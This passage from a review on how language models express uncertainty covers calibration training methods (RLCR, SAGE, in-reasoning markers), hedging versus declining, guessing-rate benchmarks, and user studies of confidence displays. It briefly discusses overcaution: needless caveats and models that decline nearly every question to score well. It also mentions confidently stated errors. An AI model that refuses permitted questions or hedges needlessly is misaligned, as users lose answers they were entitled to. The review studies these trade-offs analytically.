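RLCR alone had little effect on accuracy. Compared with the correctness reward, it lost 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 on mathematics. On unfamiliar questions, it gained 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA and lost 1.6 after training on mathematics. A version that first learned to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, against 52.5% with the correctness reward. The researchers suspect that the imitation step made the model lose some of its knowledge.

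The reward had a much larger effect than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the model trained only for correctness wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model left out the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its responses averaged 113 tokens instead of 249.

RLCR doesn't make a model's confidence fully consistent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to an unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

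*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with RLCR on mathematics stay overconfident, state their confidence in a handful of round numbers and almost never give very low values. Three similar methods have much the same problem. The paper's own method, CARE, produces a wider range of values, and RLCR had a lower ECE only on questions like those used in training.

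*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence during its reasoning as well as at the end. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that methods like RLCR often trade accuracy for calibration because they train both together. It also reports a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This metric separates overconfidence from underconfidence, but unlike AUROC, it wouldn't expose a model that always states 100% confidence, because that model's score also improves as it makes fewer mistakes.

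### Training on agreement among answers

RLCR needs an answer key. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, instead train a model to state how much its own answers vary. If the training works, a single response can report what would otherwise take many repeats to measure. The method has four steps:

1. Sample 20 responses to each question.
2. Measure the similarity of every pair from their embeddings, and multiply it by 0.8 if the final answers differ.
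3. Combine the similarities into one uncertainty target between 0 and 1.
4. Have the model write several responses that state their uncertainty, and train it to favour statements close to the target.

The last step trains only the statement of uncertainty, not the answer. If the target is 0.4 and three responses state 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, training raises the probability of stating 0.4 the most.

To calculate the target for K responses, the software puts the similarities into a table with K rows and K columns, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1. The target is

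$$u=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i.$$

For two responses with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. Two identical responses give u = 0. If the wording is nearly identical but the final answers differ, k is about 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and u is 0.47.

Semantic entropy ignores partial similarity, because it puts any two answers either in the same group or in different groups. Embeddings alone can overstate similarity, treating 52 and 53 as almost the same answer. The factor of 0.8 is a compromise between the two methods. When Shi and colleagues set it to zero, the trained model stated almost no uncertainty about any mathematics problem.

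The factor also determines the size of the target. For the same mathematics problems, the average target was 0.19 with a factor of 0 and 0.47 with a factor of 1. A stated uncertainty of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance of error, and developers would need to recalibrate it before showing it as a percentage.

The main results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 100 competition mathematics problems, training reduced the ECE from 0.546 to 0.024 and the Brier score from 0.359 to 0.020. These scores appear to measure the distance from the sampling target and not from the truth. Of the 50 answers with the lowest stated uncertainty, 13 were wrong, and of the next 30, 12 were right. Misordering on this scale would force a Brier score of at least 0.06 if the comparison were with right and wrong answers. (The paper's appendix describes these groups as confidence thresholds, but the reported percentages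 fit groups of 50 and 80 answers.)

The accuracy of the most confident answers is a better test of discrimination. On trivia questions, the untrained model was right on 39% of the most confident four fifths of its answers and 44% of the most confident half. After training, these figures were 51% and 65%. The larger gap between the two figures after training suggests better discrimination, though better answers could explain part of the change. On the mathematics problems, an earlier method that used ordinary supervised training did equally well, with 74% of the most confident half correct.

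Shi and colleagues focus on ranking rather than overall accuracy, so their results provide little evidence about whether the training made answers worse. They also acknowledge that a model can repeat the same error every time. This training would teach it to state low uncertainty about such errors.

### A final score or a marker during reasoning

A confidence score at the end of a response comes too late to change the reasoning. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared such a score with an "uncertain" marker that the model can insert while it is still working. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each design. In one example, the model trained to use the marker was asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. It identified the founder as Alice Paul, then wrote the marker when it couldn't recall her birthplace.

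A right answer added its stated confidence c to the final score, and a wrong one subtracted c. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is c(2p − 1). This is highest at c = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at c = 0 when p is below 0.5, so this isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that fully optimised it would state only 0% or 100% confidence.

The trained model hadn't reached that extreme. For example, it gave 31% of its wrong answers a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. Its good calibration may therefore depend on when training stopped. Guo and colleagues also tried a reward that treated confidence as a regression target, but confidence then collapsed to extreme values, so a rule that is more suitable in theory may still fail in practice.

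After training, average confidence fell from 87% to 40%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 36% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.23, so the training did more than lower average confidence. Guo and colleagues also sampled repeated answers to 500 questions. Where the model stated at least 70% confidence, the share of attempts that were right rose from 24% to 78%. Where it stated less than 30%, the share was 7% before training and 10% afterwards.

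Simple rescaling didn't work as well as training. In a separate comparison, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, a version that adapted to each answer reduced it to 0.166, and training reduced it to 0.036. But the trained model was underconfident on easier questions. On TriviaQA, it was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of about 48%, and its ECE of 0.211 was only slightly better than the untrained model's 0.242.

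For the marker, the rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

Using the marker earns a higher expected reward when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), or when p is below about 57%. An extra penalty discourages the model from using the marker more than twice in a response.

Across six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% after this training. Most of that gain seems to come from the model following the required format more often. Only 58.9% of its responses had a final answer line before training, compared with 99.9% afterwards. Among responses with an answer line, about 30% were right before training and 29% afterwards.

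The marker also became more common, rising from 39% of responses to 69%. The published averages imply that its rate rose from about 46% to 82% among wrong answers and from 3% to 36% among right answers. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, the marker had an AUROC of about 0.71 before training and 0.73 afterwards. The trained model therefore flagged many more errors mainly because it used the marker more often, and it was only slightly better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. The unfinished responses make the figures for the untrained model less certain.

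Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to search for documents. For the marker, a probe on the model's hidden states made the final decision. They tested 2,500 questions from five datasets:

| Method | Questions with a search | Correct after any search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never searches | 0% | 25.9% |
| Untrained, always searches | 100% | 28.4% |
| Trained final score | 48.1% | 41.6% |
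| Trained marker | 61.4% | 40.9% |

Both trained models did better than searching every time, though some of the gain may come from training improving the answers rather than the decisions about when to search. The final score led to fewer searches and slightly more correct answers overall than the marker. The difference was largest on Natural Questions, which come from real web searches. There, using the final score meant searching for 25% of questions and answering 52.4% correctly, compared with 52% and 41.4% using the marker.

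## The costs of hedging everything and of hedging nothing

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. If it states every answer flatly, a reader can't tell which 25 are wrong. Putting "probably" in front of every answer improves the calibration but, like System A's constant 60%, doesn't help the reader find the errors. In either case, a reader who checked 25 answers at random would find about six errors.

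A fixed warning under every reply, such as Google's note under AI Overviews, has the same weakness, though it may inform someone who doesn't know that such systems make mistakes. Uniform hedging can also hide real uncertainty. If "may" appears in every sentence of a biography, readers can't tell that the model had high confidence in the birthplace and low confidence in the birth year.

### What declining to answer costs

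A chatbot could avoid errors by declining to answer whenever its confidence is below a cut-off. With perfect discrimination, it would decline exactly the 25 questions it would have got wrong. Yona and colleagues simulated a more realistic signal by generating 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drawing the confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. They chose the distributions to resemble published measurements, then used isotonic regression to make the scores almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining difficulty came from the overlap rather than miscalibration.

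The simulated signal had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it only fell below 5% at 0.95 or higher. For 100 questions, the results work out as follows:

| AUROC | Right answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
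| 0.71 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 54 | 21 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.95 | at least 71 | under 4 | 5 | 20 |

The 5% target is a share of all questions, including the ones the model declines. A reader sees only the answers the model gives, and at an AUROC of 0.71, 5 of those 41 answers are wrong, or 12%. To get errors down to 5% of the answers given, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers under the distributions in the simulation. The exact figure depends heavily on how the highest scores are distributed, but it is clearly much higher than 52%.

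Published signals mostly fall between the first two rows of the table. Besides the averages for semantic entropy, Yona and colleagues cite a best AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini on biographies. Those models are old, and some newer methods do better. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate judge that reached 0.863, which is still well short of 0.95.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't fully separate their true answers from their false ones. As evidence, they cite research in which training taught models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but did not help them report factual errors. They also compare leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most models declined few questions and made many errors. The models that were more accurate when they answered also declined many more questions, and no model answered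 a large share of the questions with high accuracy.

### Hedging as a third option

Suppose a model is 60% certain of each of 100 answers, and its certainty is well calibrated. If it declines to give any of them, it withholds about 60 correct answers to avoid about 40 errors. If it states them all without hedging, the reader gets about 40 errors with no warning. Yona and colleagues propose that the model give these answers with a hedge that matches its certainty. They would reserve "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently, and treat a hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. They compare the model to a doctor, whom patients can trust without expecting omniscience, provided the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess.

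The table shows what this would change for the chatbot with an AUROC of 0.71. It uses the same cut-off as before and assumes that the score measures the model's own certainty.

| Policy | Stated flatly | Hedged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge nothing | 75 right, 25 wrong | none | none |
| Hedge everything | none | 75 right, 25 wrong | none |
| Decline below the cut-off | 36 right, 5 wrong | none | 39 right, 20 wrong |
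| Hedge below the cut-off | 36 right, 5 wrong | 39 right, 20 wrong | none |

Under the last policy, the reader gets all 75 right answers. Flat statements are right 88% of the time and hedged ones 66%. If the hedges also showed degrees of doubt, a reader with time for 25 checks could start with the least certain answers. In the simulation, that reader would find about 12 of the 25 errors, compared with six by checking at random. A confidence signal too weak for choosing which questions to decline can therefore still be good enough for choosing which answers to check.

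The proposal also covers agents that can search. A model with a search engine doesn't need to know every fact, but it still has to decide when to search and how far to trust results that contradict what it learned in training. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes awareness of uncertainty more important, and that benchmarks that grade only the final answer don't show whether an agent has it. An agent that searches for everything can score well without any sense of what it already knows.

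### Objections to faithful hedging

Faithful hedging does not flag errors that a model makes confidently. In the example, five wrong answers are still stated without a hedge, and they could do more harm than before if readers learn to trust unhedged statements. Yona and colleagues rely on adding knowledge to models to address these "honest mistakes". They present that work and better hedging as complementary, in reply to critics who fear that work on uncertainty would distract developers from making models more accurate.

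That reply is only partly convincing, because a faithful model would state with full confidence the errors it repeats every time, and such errors were no rarer in the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested.

A hedged error can also mislead. Someone who acted on all 59 hedged answers in the example would be wrong 20 times, while a chatbot that declined to answer would have caused none of those mistakes. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge invites the reader to verify the answer, though this requires users who expect hedges and can interpret them. Their reply works best when checking is easy. A reader who can't check gets 39 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the hedged answers are worth having only if a wrong one does less than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Under the new definition of "hallucination", a developer could report fewer hallucinations while the model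 made just as many false statements, so the plain error rate still needs reporting.

The proposal covers factual questions with clear answers, so a model wouldn't need to hedge in fiction. In a long text, the model could flag a single date or line of code and leave the rest alone. Companies may worry that users prefer decisive answers and will take constant hedging for incompetence, but the proposal doesn't require constant hedging.

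Hedging that matches a model's own certainty may also be harder to achieve than the argument for its feasibility implies. A model could learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, regardless of its own certainty. This would look faithful on many test questions, because models are often uncertain about rare names. Training data causes a related problem, because a fixed set of examples becomes outdated as the model's knowledge changes. If an example trains the model to write "I don't know" in reply to a question it can answer correctly, it learns to hedge when it is not uncertain. Yona and colleagues list both among the open problems.

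A single confidence score doesn't show why a model is uncertain. The model may lack the fact, or the question may be ambiguous, and the reader needs to respond differently in each case. A reader told "I don't recall the year" can look it up, while one told "it depends which museum you mean" can rephrase the question.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a measure of how often they guess when they could decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and they state that it is better to decline than to be wrong. A separate model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. What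 the company calls the hallucination rate is

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong.

The current version has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those from the first version. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's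 Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra, also at maximum effort. Google's models guessed much less often, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

The company's other scores make it possible to work out how many wrong answers some of these models gave. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. For Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% incorrect. The same kind of calculation gives these approximate results for 100 questions:

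| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest guessing rate in the table but makes fewer errors than Claude Opus 5.5, because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer errors than either, but it also gives fewer correct answers. The best choice among them depends on how harmful an error is compared with a missing answer.

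A low rate can also come from declining nearly everything. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0, and that score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. This happens to some extent in practice. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, and the small LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%, on the current one. A model can even have a fairly low rate and still give more wrong answers than correct ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% in the 2025 test, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

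The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because the test doesn't require models to state their confidence. On the net score, a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that was 80% sure of every answer would therefore do best by answering everything. It would get 80% of the questions right and decline none, so every question it didn't get right would count as a guess, and its rate would be 100%.

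Hedging earns no credit either. The published grading rules count a response as "not attempted" only when the model gives no answer, so a wrong answer is marked incorrect even if it begins with "I'm not sure, but". A model that followed Yona and colleagues' proposal could score badly under these rules even if it had properly warned readers that its answers might be wrong.

The rate also changes with the settings and the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. Gemini 4 Argon's was 4% on the current questions but 15% on the old ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the old questions, Argon was also 5 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older Google model with a much lower overall intelligence score. Argon may have declined some questions that it would otherwise have guessed correctly, although other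 differences between the models could also explain the gap.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results may be evidence against the conjecture that models can't separate what they know from what they don't. Whether they are depends on how many of the 37 questions without a full answer Carbon would have got right if it had been made to answer, which the company doesn't report. If it was 20, Carbon avoided 79% of its potential errors and gave up 26% of its potential correct answers, which is close to the simulated result for an AUROC of 0.85. If it was only 10, Carbon avoided about 86% of the errors and lost 15% of the correct answers, which would be clearly better. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of correct answers against errors because readers can't tell from a single rate whether a model has become better at recognising its errors or just more cautious.

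The test goes some way towards meeting Kalai and colleagues' request that the main benchmarks penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, giving the guessing rate a weight of 5% and accuracy on the same questions a weight of 10%.

### When a warning is worth giving

A warning costs the reader time, so the confidence below which it is worth giving depends on what an error would cost. Let k be the cost of checking an answer and L the cost of acting on a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right and a check would reveal any error, checking pays when

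$$(1-p)\,L>k,\quad\text{which means}\quad p<1-\frac{k}{L}.$$

Looking up the year Bob Marley's home became a museum might take two minutes. In a pub quiz, a mistake might be as bad as losing four minutes, so checking is worthwhile if the model is less than 50% confident. On an engraved plaque, a mistake might be as bad as losing 200 minutes, so checking is worthwhile if the model is less than 99% confident. An answer with 70% confidence therefore needs a warning for the plaque but not for the quiz.

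At high stakes, the best policy can look like uniform hedging. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, almost no answer reaches 99% confidence, so a chatbot with that signal would have to attach the warning to everything. The warning would be correct, since the reader should check everything, but stating it once would be more useful than repeating it in each sentence. Warning about only some answers would require better discrimination between right and wrong answers. It would also require many graded answers, because a sample of 200 would contain about two errors if the true success rate were 99% and about four if it were 98%, a difference too small to detect reliably.

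The choice between hedging and declining to answer also depends on the stakes. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging could therefore turn out better or worse than not answering, so the right choice for an unsure model depends on how likely each result is and how much worse a hedged wrong answer is than no answer. The same version called for more caution, and more detail about uncertainty, where mistaken reliance on an answer could have serious consequences.

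In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also counts needless caveats among the failures of an overcautious assistant. Claude can meet both requirements if it adds caveats only when it has real doubt or when being wrong would have real consequences. Anthropic revises the constitution, so later versions may differ.

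When the stakes are higher, a system should warn sooner but state the same confidence. If a medical chatbot wrote "possibly" for an answer with 90% confidence because the subject was serious, while a quiz chatbot wrote "very likely" at the same level, readers couldn't tell whether "possibly" meant doubt or caution. The medical chatbot would be clearer if it wrote "very likely, but check this with a pharmacist before changing the dose". A system often doesn't know the stakes, since someone playing a quiz and someone engraving a plaque may type the same question. If the answer states its confidence, each of them can decide whether that is high enough.

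## How people respond to scores, labels, highlighting and sources

Readers who see "70% confident" can weigh the risk of an error only if they understand it as a 70% chance of being right. Interviews suggest that people often interpret it differently.

### Readings of the word "confidence"

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight American AI users mock-ups of a chatbot discussing the side effects of a medicine. The users were 16 to 29 years old. Some mock-ups marked the answers as high or low confidence, and others gave 85% or 30%. All the interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they understood the word in different ways:

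- the chance that the answer is right
- the share of the answer that is accurate
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the AI has already checked the answer

Several people switched between these meanings during one interview.

The different meanings people give a score call for different behaviour. Suppose an answer contains ten claims and has a score of 85%. Someone who reads this as the share of claims that are accurate will expect one or two errors and may look for them. Someone who reads it as the share that comes from the source still has to judge the source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had "double-checked", and saw no need to check again. Only the first meaning matches calibration. None matches the model's own certainty, so a product that displayed that certainty would have to explain what it meant.

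Most participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague unless the system explained how it had calculated them. Many also wanted to see sources and treated the confidence figure as a reason to check the evidence rather than as evidence itself.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. But when people checked an answer, they mostly searched online or looked at the sources. The two least common methods were asking the chatbot for a confidence rating and comparing several chatbots. This may be partly because chatbots often show source links but usually don't show confidence ratings.

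### A label, a percentage or source icons beside one answer

In the main experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one question and one chatbot answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Beside or within the answer, people saw one of the following:

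- a label saying high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"
- no indicator

People rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence signal, ratings averaged 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence signal and the answer's correctness therefore had similarly small effects on ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, using them to separate right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

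The confidence signals in this experiment did not indicate whether an answer was right, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. The results still allow an estimate of the effect of an accurate signal. High confidence and correctness each raised ratings by about 0.15 points, with no sign that one changed the effect of the other. If every right answer had carried high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the gap between their ratings would have been about 0.30 points instead of 0.15, which is still small on a five-point scale.

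The indicator's format made little difference. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a plain label or source icons than with a percentage (by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations), even though the interviewees preferred percentages. People who saw an indicator often gave similar ratings for trust and perceived accuracy to people who saw none. The comparison between source icons and percentages favours the icons, because they had no low-confidence version, while some people in the percentage group saw a score of 30%.

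The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked about trust again. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. The type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust or on people's overall impression of the chatbot.

Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when people had seen high confidence and by 0.41 when they had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that errors presented with high confidence damage trust more. High confidence had made people more trusting to begin with, which probably explains part of the larger fall. Most of the damage in the experiment came from the error itself, though one interviewee had imagined a much stronger reaction to a confident error: "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

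Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative confidence indicators may be preferable because people lose more trust after a confident error. But deliberately understating confidence would make a system miscalibrated, and the extra loss of trust looks too small to justify that.

The experiment may understate the effects these indicators can have. People looked at a static screenshot, could not open the sources and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study an indicator. Each person saw only one answer, so they could not learn whether the indicator was worth attention. All the participants used AI regularly, and people with less experience might react differently.

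### Uncertainty for the whole answer, its steps or its words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave people decisions to make and recorded what they checked. They recruited 192 US adults, mostly university graduates and none with a medical job, to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, people saw an answer by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of the eight. They could open links in the answer or search Google before deciding. The researchers divided them into four equal groups:

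- One group saw no uncertainty information.
- One saw a bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.
- One saw a diagram of the reasoning, with a central claim, arguments for and against it, and a stated uncertainty for each.
- One saw the answer with its words shaded in red according to their token probability, with darker red for lower probabilities. A slider let people hide the shading on all but the least certain words.

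These were the average results:

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Single words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Highlighting single words made people agree with the AI more often, but it did not help them choose when to agree. Agreement rose from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, the effects of these two increases on accuracy nearly cancelled out. The small differences in accuracy between the four groups were not statistically significant.

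Higher agreement would have looked better with a more accurate AI. If people had behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, about 84% of their answers would have been correct with word highlighting and 79% without it. But that improvement would come from accepting more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and someone who accepted all of them would be correct 90% of the time.

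Red shading is supposed to signal doubt, so it isn't clear why it would make people more likely to agree. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people. Readers may take the unshaded words around a few red ones as confirmed. The finding may also be a fluke. It was significant at the 5% level, but the researchers tested about ten outcomes for each of three displays, so one or two such results could appear by chance.

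People checked less when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. The rate of link clicks fell from 56% without uncertainty information to 32% with the diagram, and the rate of web searches fell from 34% to 25%. The paper describes these rates as shares of questions, but one of its confidence intervals for clicks extends past 100%, so the exact figures are doubtful. People who saw the diagram also reported relying more on the AI. One said they did no checking because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

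People who saw the diagram checked less, but they did not agree with the AI more often, and their accuracy was about the same as without it. Checking less may not have hurt accuracy because the questions were hard even for people who looked things up. One participant reported verifying the information carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. A display that discourages searching could do more harm on questions that a quick search can answer.

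The uncertainty scores alone may not explain the diagram's effect, because the diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer. A version with the same arguments and no scores might have discouraged checking just as much. The displays also presented uncertainty differently, and the word display used a different signal from the other two.

The quality of the scores was another limit. Villavicencio and colleagues made sure that the three displays did not obviously contradict each other, but they did not recalibrate the scores or choose answers for which the scores were informative, because they wanted to reproduce what current methods deliver, including high confidence in wrong answers. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not match the quality of its answers and paid less attention to it. The experiment is therefore a realistic test of unreliable signals, but it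 provides little evidence about what the same displays could do with reliable ones.

### Highlighting code that is likely to need changes

An earlier experiment kept the style of highlighting the same and changed what was highlighted. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers at a large US technology company to complete three short Python tasks. For each task, they received code containing errors, written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked once with no highlights, once with highlights on low-probability tokens, and once with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably edit.

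To find the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same code, six for each task. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They then set the token-probability cut-off so that both methods highlighted almost the same amount of text, 203 and 205 characters over the three tasks.

In one task, Codex's code was supposed to convert a number to base 7 but added an unwanted zero to every result. The highlights based on token probability marked correct words such as "class", "if", "else" and "return", probably because the model could have continued in other ways at those points. The highlights based on edits marked only the unwanted zero.

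| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with those based on token probability. With the edit-based highlights, they also typed significantly less than with no highlights, and they were faster by a margin just short of significance. Test results were better with the edit-based highlights on all three tasks, but the difference was not significant. Highlights based on token probability had no clear benefit over no highlights.

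Programmers changed 65% of the tokens marked as likely edits, compared with 46% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. For tokens with low probability, the figures were 26% and 23%. One participant ignored the low-probability highlights completely because there were so many. People seem to follow highlights that point to plausible problems and disregard the rest, so improving the choice of what to highlight may matter more than improving how the highlights look.

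The edit-based signal had an advantage that no product would have, because people had already corrected the code used in the test. A company could train a model on records of how users edit generated code and apply it to new code, but its highlights would be less accurate. Such a model would also miss errors that programmers tend to overlook, because those errors leave no edits to learn from. The real difference in time may be larger than the table shows, because each task had a 10-minute limit. About 70% of programmers ran out of time with no highlights or with the token-probability highlights, compared with 44% with the edit-based ones.

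Highlights cannot mark missing code. The base 7 code also lacked a line for one special case, which the automatic tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers who had the edit-based highlights removed the zero and submitted the code without adding the missing line, as did two of the eleven who had no highlights. These groups are too small to show whether highlighting made the mistake more likely. But several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct, which would be risky with any signal that misses errors.

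In interviews afterwards, almost all the programmers rejected exact probabilities for each token because they had no time to interpret them. They also disliked a single score for the whole program, because they still would not know where to look. Some liked shading with several levels of intensity, and others wanted highlights for whole lines or blocks. Many asked for the reason behind a highlight, since they could not tell from the highlight alone whether to delete the marked word, replace it or add something.

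### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, and these can affect a reader's confidence even if the product shows no score. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and source links on 308 US adults. Each person answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which got half of them right. Theta gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three source links, or both.

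The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. This is why people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones when they saw nothing else. The last column is the average over right and wrong AI answers.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
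|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, much as word highlighting did in the medical experiment. Sources made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who saw sources made fewer mistakes, but the sources also raised their confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

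Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, Theta's answer was yes when the question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83% of the time when it was consistent. A contradiction therefore works as an unintended confidence signal for readers who notice it. However, only three of the twelve wrong answers had contradictory explanations, so the difference could partly come from those three questions. None of the right answers had one, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

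Most people did not open the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and 45 clicked on all four occasions when Theta offered them. Here is how often people answered correctly:

| | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources offered, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

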